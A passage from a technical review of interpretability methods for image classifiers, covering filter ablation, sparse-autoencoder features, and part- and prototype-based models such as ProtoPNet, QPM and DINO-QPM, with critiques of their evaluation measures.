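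The study also encoded each region separately, so that no information could pass between regions, and measured accuracy before and after retraining the last layers under this restriction. The table gives results for the bird dataset, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour. ProtoPNet runs on a transformer here, so its figures cannot be compared with those from Sacha and colleagues. ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer are transformer models that explain their classifications through parts, and SOP explains them through groups of patches. IsoPartFormer is the study's own model.

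| Model | Retained evidence | Conflation | Normal accuracy | Regions encoded separately | Separately, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.7% | 49.0% | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 9.8% | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 66.0% | 42.8% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| SOP | 11.6% | 1.7% | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |
| IsoPartFormer | 5.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% (with full attention) | – | 91.9% |

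Five part- and prototype-based models kept between 62% and 108% of the evidence when the part's pixels were replaced with the mean colour, blur or noise. Values above 100% mean the evidence grew. Some of the remaining evidence may come from the replacement pixels. IsoPartFormer gives a rough estimate of how much, because it cannot use other regions. It kept 5.9% with the mean colour and 18.8% with blur, which preserves the part's rough colours. These amounts are far too small to explain ProtoPNet's results.

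Removing the other regions barely changed ProtoViT's evidence for a region, but removing the region itself also left most of that evidence in place. ProtoViT's low conflation therefore doesn't show that the evidence comes from the region. Either the same information is available in several places, or the scores stay high for almost any input. SOP has low values on both measures partly because its groups of patches overlap almost completely, so removing the other groups removes few of a group's own pixels.

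The drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. Models trained on whole pictures may do badly on fragments simply because fragments are unfamiliar. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, which fits this explanation, but ProtoPNet recovered much less. *Keeping Parts Honest* warns against treating the size of the drop as the share of a decision that depends on leaked information.

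IsoPartFormer avoids the problem by processing each part alone. It adds separate terms for pairs of parts, because some evidence depends on two parts together, and the class score is the exact sum of all the terms. A version with the same parts but full attention retained 86.0% of the evidence and had a conflation of 20.4%, so the choice of parts cannot explain the difference. In that version, a part's assigned contribution also poorly predicted the effect of removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.90 when the parts were processed separately.

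No equivalent figures appear to exist for ConvNeXt. Convolution mixes information more gradually than attention does, so ConvNeXt's final cells may contain less information from elsewhere in the image, but their receptive fields are wide enough for the same problem to occur. Processing parts separately would not fully solve the problem. IsoPartFormer uses features of the whole image to set the boundaries between parts, so pixels outside a part can still affect its outline.

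## Switching filters off to see whether the classifier needs them

Masking part of a picture shows what a filter's response depends on. To find out whether the classifier in turn depends on that response, researchers leave the picture alone and set the filter's activation map to zero. The effect of this ablation on class c is the average drop in the class score over N pictures of the class:

δ(k, c) = (1/N) Σᵢ [S(c; xᵢ) − S(c; xᵢ without filter k)]

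In ResNet-50, pooling feeds directly into the linear layer, so zeroing channel k of the final convolutional layer removes exactly one term from the score for class c. The score drops by w(k, c) times the average of F(k). In the earlier example with two channels, ablating map A lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5. AlexNet has three more layers with weights after its last convolutional layer, so researchers have to measure the drop instead of calculating it with this formula.

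Zero is not always a neutral value. In networks that replace negative values with zero, a zero usually means that the filter found nothing, but it can also mean that something in the picture suppressed the filter. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes units that become more active when a concept is absent. For example, a classifier can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of features typical of other dogs. Zeroing such a unit imitates a picture in which the concept is present. ConvNeXt's final activations can be negative, so zero may be a middling value there, and setting a channel to zero can raise its output.

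### The filters that mattered in AlexNet

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of their main AlexNet in turn. They called a filter discriminative for a class if its δ was more than twice the standard deviation of δ across all 256 filters. On average, nine filters met this threshold per class, and 105 different filters met it for at least one of the 16 classes, so few filters mattered for more than one or two classes.

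The figure of nine means little by itself because the threshold is relative. If the drops followed a bell curve around zero, about six of 256 filters would pass. Removing filters in groups is more informative. The average class score was 69.2 with all filters active. Zeroing the discriminative filters lowered it by 48.6, and zeroing all the others, about 247 per class, lowered it by 28.8. The few discriminative filters thus had more influence than all the others together, but the others still contributed substantially to the score.

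The annotators judged that 40% of the discriminative filters responded to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% responded to something else the annotators could name, mostly fragments or combinations of parts, and 4% to background. Only 18% responded to nothing nameable, compared with 78% of all filters. The most influential filters responded to wheels for bicycles, to parts of the head for cats, and more to the body, including the legs, for horses.

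The contrast between 40% and 7% probably overstates how much the network relies on part-specific filters, because the 7% includes filters that hardly respond to the class and so cannot affect its score. A fairer comparison would use only filters that are about equally active on the class.

In a companion test, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues kept all the filters and blacked out one labelled part at a time. Wheels were the only part that mattered much for bicycles. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows mattered most for buses. Torsos were important for horses and cows but less important for cats and dogs, possibly because many pet photographs are close-ups of the head. The outline of a blacked-out part stays visible, so the test may underestimate the importance of parts with a distinctive shape.

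Across the 105 parts, the drop in score had a correlation of 0.65 with how well the network's filters detected the part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that networks learn the parts that help with recognition. But blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture, and part size had a correlation of 0.87 with the drop and 0.7 with the detection scores. These figures imply that the correlation between the drop and detection is only about 0.1 once size is held constant, so the blackout test is weak evidence for their conclusion.

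### Overall accuracy and single classes

Switching off one filter usually changes a network's overall accuracy very little. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) also found that a unit's selectivity for a class poorly predicted how much removing the unit would harm performance, and suggested that selectivity might even be harmful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that accuracy on particular classes can fall even when overall accuracy barely changes.

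In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, zeroing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Chance inflates these figures somewhat, because they are the largest drops among 365 classes, each tested on only 200 pictures. Still, the drops often made sense. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel filter did the most damage to classes in which wheels are important.

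Zhou and colleagues also removed filters one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random filters made a negligible difference. Removing filters that matched a labelled concept well tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, but a filter's class selectivity predicted this damage better, probably because many classes share a concept. For example, a wheel filter can contribute to recognising cars, tractors and bicycles without being decisive for any of them.

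### Sparse features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma used both kinds of test, blurring the image where a feature responded and, separately, removing the feature from the network. Sharma fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish 70 aircraft families in FGVC-Aircraft, a collection of 10,000 photographs. It reached a test accuracy of 92.2%.

The sparse autoencoder took the 768 values x of one cell of the final grid and computed 8,192 feature activations z, from which it then reconstructed the original values:

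z = ReLU(W x + b)  and  x̂ = V z + d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusted W, V, b and d to minimise the mean squared difference between x̂ and x, plus 0.01 times the mean of |z|. The second term favours solutions in which few features are active at once. The reconstruction accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the test activations.

For every feature, Sharma collected the 50 cells with the highest activations in the test photographs. Sharma then inspected the 100 features whose top cells had the strongest activations, and picked eight that had a recognisable theme and covered different structures. None of the eight responded only to its theme. The landing gear feature, for instance, sometimes responded to engines. The table shows the results of both tests for these eight features. "Blur" means blurring the 3 × 3 block of cells around the feature's strongest response, and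 "removal" means setting the feature to zero in all 49 cells.

| Main theme of the feature | Most common family in its top 50 | Predictions changed by blur (random block) | Score drop, blur | Score drop, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | A330, 36% | 54% (6%) | 5.85 | 0.01 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 38% (10%) | 4.77 | 0.08 |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 4% (2%) | 4.30 | 0.07 |
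| Rear landing gear strut and nearby areas | Dash 8, 100% | 24% (2%) | 5.64 | 0.15 |
| Cabin windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 16% (6%) | 4.22 | 0.04 |
| Biplane struts | DH-82, 98% | 6% (2%) | 2.69 | 0.12 |
| Areas near wing and engines | Boeing 747, 100% | 22% (2%) | 4.63 | 0.24 |
| Cabin windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 12% (6%) | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 22% (4.5%) | 4.50 | 0.10 |

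Blurring the block changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for random blocks, and lowered the score of the correct class by 4.50, compared with 1.07. Blurring only the central cell changed 1.5% of predictions, compared with 0.5% for a random cell. Removing a feature from the network changed no predictions, whether from its strongest cell or from the whole grid. These results do not include the autoencoder's own errors, because Sharma measured them against activations that the autoencoder had reconstructed with every feature in place.

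The random blocks are a weak control because they may fall mostly on sky or runway. A full 3 × 3 block covers 96 × 96 pixels, or 18% of the picture, but random blocks centred on the edge of the grid are smaller because they lie partly outside the picture. The comparison shows that blurring the selected areas does more damage than blurring an average area, but the same could be true of almost any part of the aircraft. Random blocks on the same aircraft would be a better control.

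The 50 cases per feature also probably come from fewer than 50 photographs. The test set has about 1,000 photographs for 70 families, or 14 per family on average, so the 49 strut cells from the DH-82 probably include several from the same photograph. Sharma chose the features by hand and tested them only where they were strongest, so the averages may not hold for the other 8,184 features. They also may not hold for other networks, because the study covers only one classifier, one dataset and one autoencoder.

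### Why blurring and removal disagree

Blurring an area disturbs everything the network computes from it, while removal affects only one feature. The difference is easy to estimate because only pooling, normalisation and a linear layer follow the final grid. Removing a feature completely lowered the score by 0.098 on average, about 2% of the drop from blurring. Nearly all the drop from blurring must therefore have come through other features. Some of it may also have come from the blur itself, since a sharp aircraft with one blurred patch is unlike the training pictures.

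Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft family is distributed over several features and places. The removal results support the claim about places. Removing a feature from its strongest cell lowered the score by 0.007, and removing it everywhere lowered the score 14 times as much. Pooling weights every cell equally, so the feature's total activation was probably about 14 times its highest value. For the strut feature, the ratio is about 20. A feature confined to one or two struts would have a much lower ratio, so the gallery of strongest patches makes this feature look more localized than it is.

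The cause of a filter's response may also lie outside its strongest cell. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced features of a vision transformer back to the image patches that drove them, and these often differed from the patches where the features were most active. One feature that seemed to respond to open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose. The same mismatch is possible in ConvNeXt, which would help explain why blurring one cell had so little effect and blurring nine had so much.

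Redundancy is another possible explanation. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, distinguish how much a channel reveals about the correct answer from how well other channels in its layer could replace it. To measure overlap with the other channels, they average

−½ log(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the channel's activations and those of one other channel. The expression is 0 for uncorrelated channels and grows without limit as two channels become copies of each other. Their second measure of replaceability is how strongly a channel passes on variation in its input. In three networks trained on small pictures, this second measure had almost no correlation with relevance to the task (0.012 on average). When the researchers removed channels, the two measures of replaceability predicted the loss of accuracy better than task relevance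 did. A pilot experiment with ConvNeXt-Tiny pointed the same way. A filter can thus respond to a highly informative part and still be dispensable.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) reports that the final layer of ConvNeXt-Base, a larger ConvNeXt with 1,024 final channels, is highly redundant. Removing 90% of the channels lowered accuracy on a 100-class dataset only from 88.2% to 87.5%, and keeping a random tenth worked as well as a careful selection. However, Shu trained a new linear layer for each set of remaining channels, so the result shows that a small sample of channels contains most of the information, but not that the original classifier would work without the rest.

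Sharma's classifier kept its original linear layer, and no later step could make up for a missing feature. Redundancy here means that the other features already add enough to the score to keep the correct class ahead. Sharma suggests that future work remove groups of related features to see how many must be removed to change a prediction.

### Measuring contributions directly

Instead of removing units one at a time, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each unit of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score. They used a method called Integrated Gradients:

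1. The method starts from a baseline picture and changes it into the real one in ten steps.
2. At each step, it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the rate at which the class score changes with that activation.
3. It adds up the ten products. The contributions of all units in a layer then sum approximately to the difference between the scores of the two pictures.

Adding up a channel's contributions over all positions gives one number per channel. The researchers did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and measured how concentrated the numbers were with the Hoyer index. For n values v(1), …, v(n), it is

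(√n − Σ|v(i)| / √(Σ v(i)²)) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all values are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. The four-cell map (1, 1, 1, 1) from the earlier example scores 0, and (4, 0, 0, 0) scores 1. At every layer examined, contributions were more concentrated in a few channels than activations were, and the concentration increased with depth.

Contributions also came from fewer places in the picture than activations did. Channels in the middle of the network responded to edges or textures in many parts of a picture, but only a few of those responses affected the class score. An activation map for such a channel therefore exaggerates how much of the picture the classifier uses through it.

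This spatial difference should largely disappear in the final layer, which the published example maps do not cover. There the score changes at the same rate, w(k, c)/49, with every cell of channel k. Apart from the baseline, the contribution map is the activation map multiplied by a constant, so the two are equally sparse. The contributions add the class weight, which shows whether a strongly active channel raises the score, lowers it or barely affects it.

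Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive channel contributions to find groups of channels that act together. It had three times as many groups as there were channels and accounted for 85% of the variance, averaged over layers, compared with 84% for an autoencoder trained on activations. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most correlated with the class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels had the reverse effect. Across many classes, grouping channels by contributions identified the necessary channels better than grouping them by activations. Removing a class took a group of channels, which fits the small effects of single features in the aircraft study.

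These groups correspond to classes and not necessarily to parts. Shu started instead from a part, the tail of one Birman cat, by projecting each final channel back into the picture and ranking the channels by how much of the result fell on the tail. Shu then applied this ranking from a single photograph to all test pictures of the breed. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the channels most concentrated on the tail were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last and 0.83 when the order was random. The tail-related channels therefore mattered more than average. But channels that respond to any part of the cat may matter more than those that respond to the background, so the experiment would need rankings based on other areas of the cat to show that the tail itself was the reason.

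## Training filters to respond to one part

Because ordinary training does not directly reward a filter for responding to only one part, some methods add a second term to the training objective to encourage this. The methods in this section use no part labels, so people can only find out after training which part, if any, a filter detects.

### One template for each position

In an early attempt, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from the idea that a part filter's activation map should contain one compact peak, or nothing if the part is absent. On a grid of n × n cells the peak can be in n² places, so they gave each filter n² templates and one more for absence. The template for a peak at cell μ has the value

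T(μ; i, j) = τ · max(1 − β · d / n, −1)

at cell (i, j). Here d is the number of steps along rows and columns from μ to that cell, τ is a small positive constant, and β is 4. On a 7 × 7 grid, and in units of τ, the template is 1 at the peak, 0.43 at the four neighbouring cells, −0.14 two steps away, −0.71 three steps away and −1 everywhere else. The template for absence is −1 in every cell.

To see how well a map A fits a template, one multiplies the two cell by cell and adds up the products. A map with a single peak of 4 scores 4τ on the matching template. A second peak of 4 in a distant corner would contribute −4τ and bring the total to zero. The fit then becomes a probability,

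p(A | T) = exp(Σ A(i, j) · T(i, j)) / Z(T)

where Z(T) makes the probabilities of all training maps add up to 1. The extra loss for the filter is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_A p(A | T) · log(p(A | T) / p(A))

Mutual information measures how much a map reveals about which template applies. All templates have the same prior probability p(T), which is 1 in 50 on a 7 × 7 grid. The loss is low if each map fits one template well and the others badly. Zhang and colleagues show that minimising the loss reduces uncertainty about whether the picture belongs to the filter's class and where in the grid the part lies.

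In practice, the method works as follows:

1. For each picture, it finds the cell with the highest activation and selects the template for that cell.
2. It multiplies the map by this template and sets negative values to zero. On a 7 × 7 grid, only the peak and its four neighbours can survive this mask. The next layer receives the masked map.
3. During training, it assigns each filter to the class whose pictures activate it most. For pictures of that class, the loss pushes the map towards the selected template. For all other pictures, it pushes the map towards the template for absence.

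The network still applies the mask after training. Since a new picture has no class label, the network never uses the template for absence as a mask. A filter can therefore pass on one compact spot of activation even when its part is missing, so a tidy heatmap of a masked channel isn't evidence that the filter has detected its part.

### What the templates achieved

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and two shallower relatives of VGG-16, and to a new layer that they added on top. They left out ResNets because skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, mix the patterns of different filters in one map. ConvNeXt also has skip connections, so the results may not carry over to it.

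The part score, like Network Dissection, starts by marking the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations. The score is the share of pictures in which the marked area overlaps a labelled part with an intersection over union above 0.2, using the part that fits the filter best. The parts were broad, such as head, torso, legs and tail. The second measure, location instability, uses the distance between the filter's peak and a landmark such as the head, divided by the picture's diagonal. It is the standard deviation of this value across pictures.

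*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, adds two controls, one with an ordinary extra layer and one with the mask but not the loss. The table gives averages for networks that each recognise one of six kinds of animal from PASCAL-Part.

| Network | Part score, ordinary → mask and loss | Instability, ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and loss |
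|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The improvement for VGG-16 means the distance varied by about 30 pixels instead of 44 in an image 224 pixels wide. The mask alone produced this improvement. The mutual information loss, the more elaborate part of the method, made almost no difference to stability in the top layer, although Zhang and colleagues report that it helped in the layer below.

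The loss made the maps cleaner before masking. In VGG-16, 57% of the activation fell where the selected template was positive, compared with 37% for a network trained with the mask only. The other 43% fell outside the area that the mask keeps. Some of the rise in the part score may come from the mask, because the score uses masked maps. An ordinary map with peaks on both the head and the leg marks a larger area, so it overlaps less well with either part.

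### A stable location is not necessarily a part

A filter that detects nothing can still get a perfect score for location instability. Suppose a filter always peaks at the centre of the frame, whatever the picture shows. Half of the cows face left, with their heads 80 pixels left of the centre, and the other half face right, with their heads 80 pixels right of it. The distance from peak to head is 80 pixels in every picture, so the instability is zero.

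Real heads vary more than this, but Zhang and colleagues cropped the animals to their bounding boxes for these networks, which makes positions in the frame more regular. Neither version of the study appears to report the natural baseline, the instability of a fixed point at the centre, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from filters responding to parts and how much comes from the cropping.

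The part score is better evidence, since the marked area has to overlap the outline of the part in each picture. But a filter that always marked the middle of a tight crop would often overlap the torso. When Zhang and colleagues named the trained filters by hand, torso was the most common label for birds (37% of filters) and dogs (39%). For cats, 56% of the filters responded to eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. The shift test described earlier would show whether the filters follow the parts or mark a fixed area.

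Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes one object per picture and that many filters cover regions without a name, such as the head and neck together. They add that location instability makes no sense for a snake, because the distance between its head and tail varies.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. The change lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 98.7% to 95.4% when it had to tell one kind of PASCAL-Part animal from other pictures, so its errors more than tripled. On bird photographs, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. But when the networks had to tell six kinds of animal apart, the change raised VGG-16's accuracy from 89.7% to 91.6% and VGG-M's from 81.9% to 88.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters make later training easier. The extra layer could also explain the improvement, because the accuracy comparison does not include a network with an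 ordinary extra layer.

### Rewarding filters for looking in different places

The template loss ties each filter to one class, on the assumption that classes do not share parts. This suits a cat detector, but a classifier for 200 species of bird would need separate beak filters for each species. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, wanted filters that many classes share. Their feature diversity loss encourages the filters that matter for a prediction to respond in different places, without prescribing the shape of any single map.

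The calculation has three steps. The first applies a softmax to each map, i.e. it replaces every activation with its exponential and divides by the sum, so that the cells of each map add up to 1. The second weights the map by its importance for the predicted class ĉ:

s(k; x, y) = softmax(A(k))(x, y) · F(k) / max F · |w(k, ĉ)| / ‖w(ĉ)‖

As before, F(k) is the mean of channel k and w(k, ĉ) its class weight. The term max F is the largest mean of any channel, and ‖w(ĉ)‖ is the length of the class's weight vector. The third step takes the highest value at each cell across all channels and adds these values up:

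diversity loss = −Σ_(x, y) max_k s(k; x, y)

Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a constant times this term, so a larger sum is better.

If two normalised maps on a two-cell grid are both (0.9, 0.1), the highest values in the two cells are 0.9 and 0.1, which sum to 1.0 before any weighting. If one map is (0.9, 0.1) and the other is (0.1, 0.9), the sum is 1.8. Two flat maps of (0.5, 0.5) again give 1.0. The loss therefore favours maps that are concentrated in different places.

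However, filters that respond in different places may not respond to different parts. Two filters could divide one wing between them, or one could respond to the bird and the other to the branch it sits on. Filters tied to the left and right of the frame would also give a low loss. The loss is computed separately for each picture, so if two filters marked the head and the tail in one picture and swapped roles in the next, the sum would be the same. Only the classification loss can push a filter to keep to one part across pictures, because classification depends on each filter responding to something consistent for the classes that use it.

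### Five filters per class

Norrenbrock and colleagues combined the diversity loss with a much smaller final layer. Their SLDD-Model (for "sparse low-dimensional decision") starts with a network such as ResNet-50, trained with this loss. An algorithm then selects 50 of the 2,048 filters and fits a linear layer in which each class uses about five of them. Finally, the rest of the network trains further with this layer fixed, so that the filters adapt to it. With 200 bird species, each filter contributes to 20 species on average, so it can't easily become a detector for just one.

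To measure the effect, Norrenbrock and colleagues took the five maps with the largest weights for the predicted class, applied the softmax, added up the highest value at each cell and divided by five. This measure, diversity@5, ranges from 20% to 100%. In the finished model, the loss raised it from 46.5% to 72.6% on birds and from 43.7% to 74.8% on Stanford Cars. The large rise is unsurprising because the loss is a weighted version of the measure. Accuracy rose slightly, from 83.4% to 84.0% on birds and from 91.1% to 92.0% on cars.

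The surviving filters do not all correspond to parts. Some matched colour attributes labelled in the bird dataset, one matched the attribute for a needle-shaped bill, and others matched no labelled attribute. In a model trained on aircraft, one filter seemed to respond to planes with four engines, a property of the whole aircraft.

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) simplifies the weights used in its predecessor, the SLDD-Model. Each filter counts for a class, against it, or not at all, and all nonzero weights have the same size. The method also alternates several times between fitting the final layer and retraining the network. Equal weights make it harder for one filter to determine the predicted class alone. The most important filter supplied 47% of the total effect on the predicted class in the SLDD-Model and 30% in Q-SENN, compared with the 20% expected if five filters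 contributed equally.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested the models on TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which each species has its own kind of background in training but a random one in the test. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 39.4%, while the SLDD-Model reached 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. This is good evidence that their filters depend less on the background, but it doesn't show whether each filter responds to only one part of the bird.

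### Choosing the filters exactly

In the most recent of these convolutional models, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, gave every class exactly five filters, each with a weight of 1. The class score is then simply the sum of five channel means. To choose the filters, they solve an optimisation problem that maximises

Σ_(k, c) a(k, c) · w(k, c) · s(k) − Σ_(k, k′) r(k, k′) · s(k) · s(k′) + Σ_k b(k) · s(k)

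Here s(k) is 1 if the model keeps filter k and 0 otherwise, and w(k, c) is 1 if class c uses filter k. The first sum favours filters whose means correlate with their classes, where a(k, c) is the correlation. The second penalises keeping two filters that correlate with the same classes, and the third rewards filters whose strong responses are concentrated in a small area. No two classes may have the same five filters. Solving a slightly relaxed version for the bird dataset usually takes under four hours.

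QPMs are designed to let people compare classes directly. In one trained on ImageNet, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four filters and differ only in the fifth, which responds to the head. As expected, the model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler when the head was hidden.

Norrenbrock and colleagues replaced diversity@5 with SID@5 for their comparison because diversity@5 depends on the size of the activations. Its softmax turns the map (2, 0) into (0.88, 0.12) but (0.2, 0) into (0.55, 0.45), although the two maps differ only in scale. SID@5 first divides each map by its average size. PIP-Net, whose channels serve as prototypes, scored 20.5% on diversity@5 and 99.1% on SID@5. The training loss still uses the plain softmax, so a network whose maps already peak in different places can improve the loss just by increasing its activations.

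Another measure, class-independence, measures how general the filters are across classes. It is calculated by taking the largest share of each filter's total activation that comes from any single class, averaging these shares over all filters and subtracting the result from 100%. A filter that responded equally to 20 species and to no others would score 95%.

The table compares the models, all based on ResNet-50. Each entry gives the result for birds, cropped to the bird, and then for cars.

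| Model | Filters kept | Accuracy | Diversity (SID@5) | Class-independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 86.6%, 92.1% | 57.7%, 54.4% | 98.0%, 97.8% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 84.5%, 91.1% | 88.2%, 88.6% | 96.2%, 95.6% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 84.7%, 91.5% | 93.3%, 94.4% | 95.5%, 94.8% |
| QPM | 50 | 85.1%, 91.8% | 90.1%, 89.6% | 97.0%, 96.5% |

QPM loses only 1.5 points of accuracy on birds and 0.3 on cars while using about 2% of the filters, which strongly supports the claim that a small final layer is enough. The other two columns are less informative about parts. A filter that responded equally to everything would have the highest possible class-independence, 99.5% for 200 equally common species. The ordinary network has the best class-independence score in the table. Diversity, like the loss, concerns places within a picture.

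Norrenbrock and colleagues say that QPM's filters are polysemantic. One filter separates the Bronzed Cowbird, which has a red eye, from the otherwise similar Shiny Cowbird. In pictures of these two species, its activation rises by almost four times its average when the annotators noted a red eye. The connection is much weaker across all 200 species, because the filter also responds to other things in other birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues suspect that their filters generally have one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset, but they give only this example.

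A plausible reason is that a filter's second meaning often does little harm. If a red-eye filter also responds to a striped wing on a sparrow, the cowbird's score stays low because the sparrow shares few of the cowbird's other four filters. With 50 filters for 200 species, such reuse may even be efficient. Having few filters thus makes the final layer easier to read, but it may also encourage each filter to take on several meanings. The Q-SENN study notes that determining how well people understand such models would require experiments with human subjects.

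### The same method on a frozen transformer

QPM retrains the whole network. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) instead leaves a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) unchanged and trains only a small network on top. The foundation model is DINOv2, the transformer trained without labels that was mentioned earlier for its position channels. It divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches and computes 768 numbers for each. The small network converts each patch's numbers into 512 new channels, without combining patches. The channels are then averaged over all patches, and QPM's method selects 50 of them and assigns five to each class. A further penalty on the average size of the activations suppresses responses in the background.

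Zimmermann and colleagues checked where the channels respond by measuring plausibility, the share of the activation behind a prediction that falls on the bird or within one patch of its outline. The table gives their results on uncropped bird photographs. The linear classifier uses DINOv2's summary vector, a list of numbers that describes the whole picture.

| Model | Accuracy | Plausibility | Diversity (SID@5) | Class-independence |
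|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2's summary vector | 87.9% | 42.6% | 50.9% | 99.2% |
| DINO-QPM before selecting channels | 78.1% | 32.7% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| QPM on ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 89.6% | 96.8% |

On cars, DINO-QPM reached 94.0%, compared with 91.7% for the linear classifier. More restricted models are not usually more accurate, and the penalty on activations seems to be part of the reason this one was, since raising the penalty improved both accuracy and plausibility. The second row shows that the channels were already highly diverse before the selection and further training, yet only a third of the relevant activation fell on the bird. Channels can evidently score high on diversity while responding mostly to the background.

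The evidence for a response is harder to locate in a transformer because attention mixes information between patches. In DINO-QPM, this mixing happens inside the frozen model, so the new training cannot undo it. ResNet-50's filters also have wide receptive fields, but retraining can change how distant pixels affect them.

Two of Zimmermann and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this matters. In the first, they classified pictures from the summary vector but drew the maps from the patches. Plausibility rose to 99.2%, although the classifier did not use the maps directly. A map can therefore match the bird's location almost perfectly without showing what the classifier used.

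In the second, they compared versions of DINOv2 by how similar the average patch vector was to the summary vector. The similarity was 43.9% for the standard model and only 2.2% for a larger one, which was less accurate on birds (86.5%). They suggest that the larger model's patches contain too little information about the whole picture. If so, DINO-QPM is accurate partly because its patches are not purely local. The smallest model fits this pattern less well, since its similarity was 42.9% but its accuracy was 83.4%.

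DINOv2 also tends to store information about the whole picture in unimportant background patches, unless it has extra slots, called registers, for that purpose. Without registers, DINO-QPM's accuracy fell to 83.3% and its plausibility to 73.5%.

One of DINO-QPM's channels responds at the beak and separates Brewer's Blackbird from the Rusty Blackbird, two species that birdwatchers also tell apart by the beak. The masking test from *Keeping Parts Honest* would show whether the channel depends on the beak.

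## How prototype-based methods use filters

Prototype-based methods also don't specify in advance which part a detector will respond to, but they link each detector to patches from the training images. They justify a classification by showing which areas of the new image resemble those patches. A detector can be a learned vector, a channel of the final convolutional layer or a mixture of channels.

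### ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach with ProtoPNet, whose heatmaps came up earlier. ProtoPNet takes the convolutional layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, and adds two layers of 1 × 1 filters, which combine the channels within a cell but do not reach neighbouring cells. The second added layer maps every value to between 0 and 1. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. A prototype p is a vector of the same length. Each class has ten prototypes, so a classifier for 200 bird species has 2,000.

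ProtoPNet classifies a picture in four steps:

1. It computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² between each prototype and each of the 49 cells.
2. It turns each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, max pooling keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining numbers by class weights and adds them up.

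The similarity formula gives much higher scores to close matches. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an identical vector, 2.4 for a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.7 for a squared distance of 1.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a photographed red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of the same species. This similarity was multiplied by a class weight of 1.180, which added 7.669 points to the score for that species. A match on the wing added 4.950. In total, the red-bellied woodpecker class received 32.736 points and the similar red-cockaded woodpecker class received 16.886.

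Training has three stages. In the first, the convolutional layers and the prototypes change together. The final weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. Two terms join the usual classification loss:

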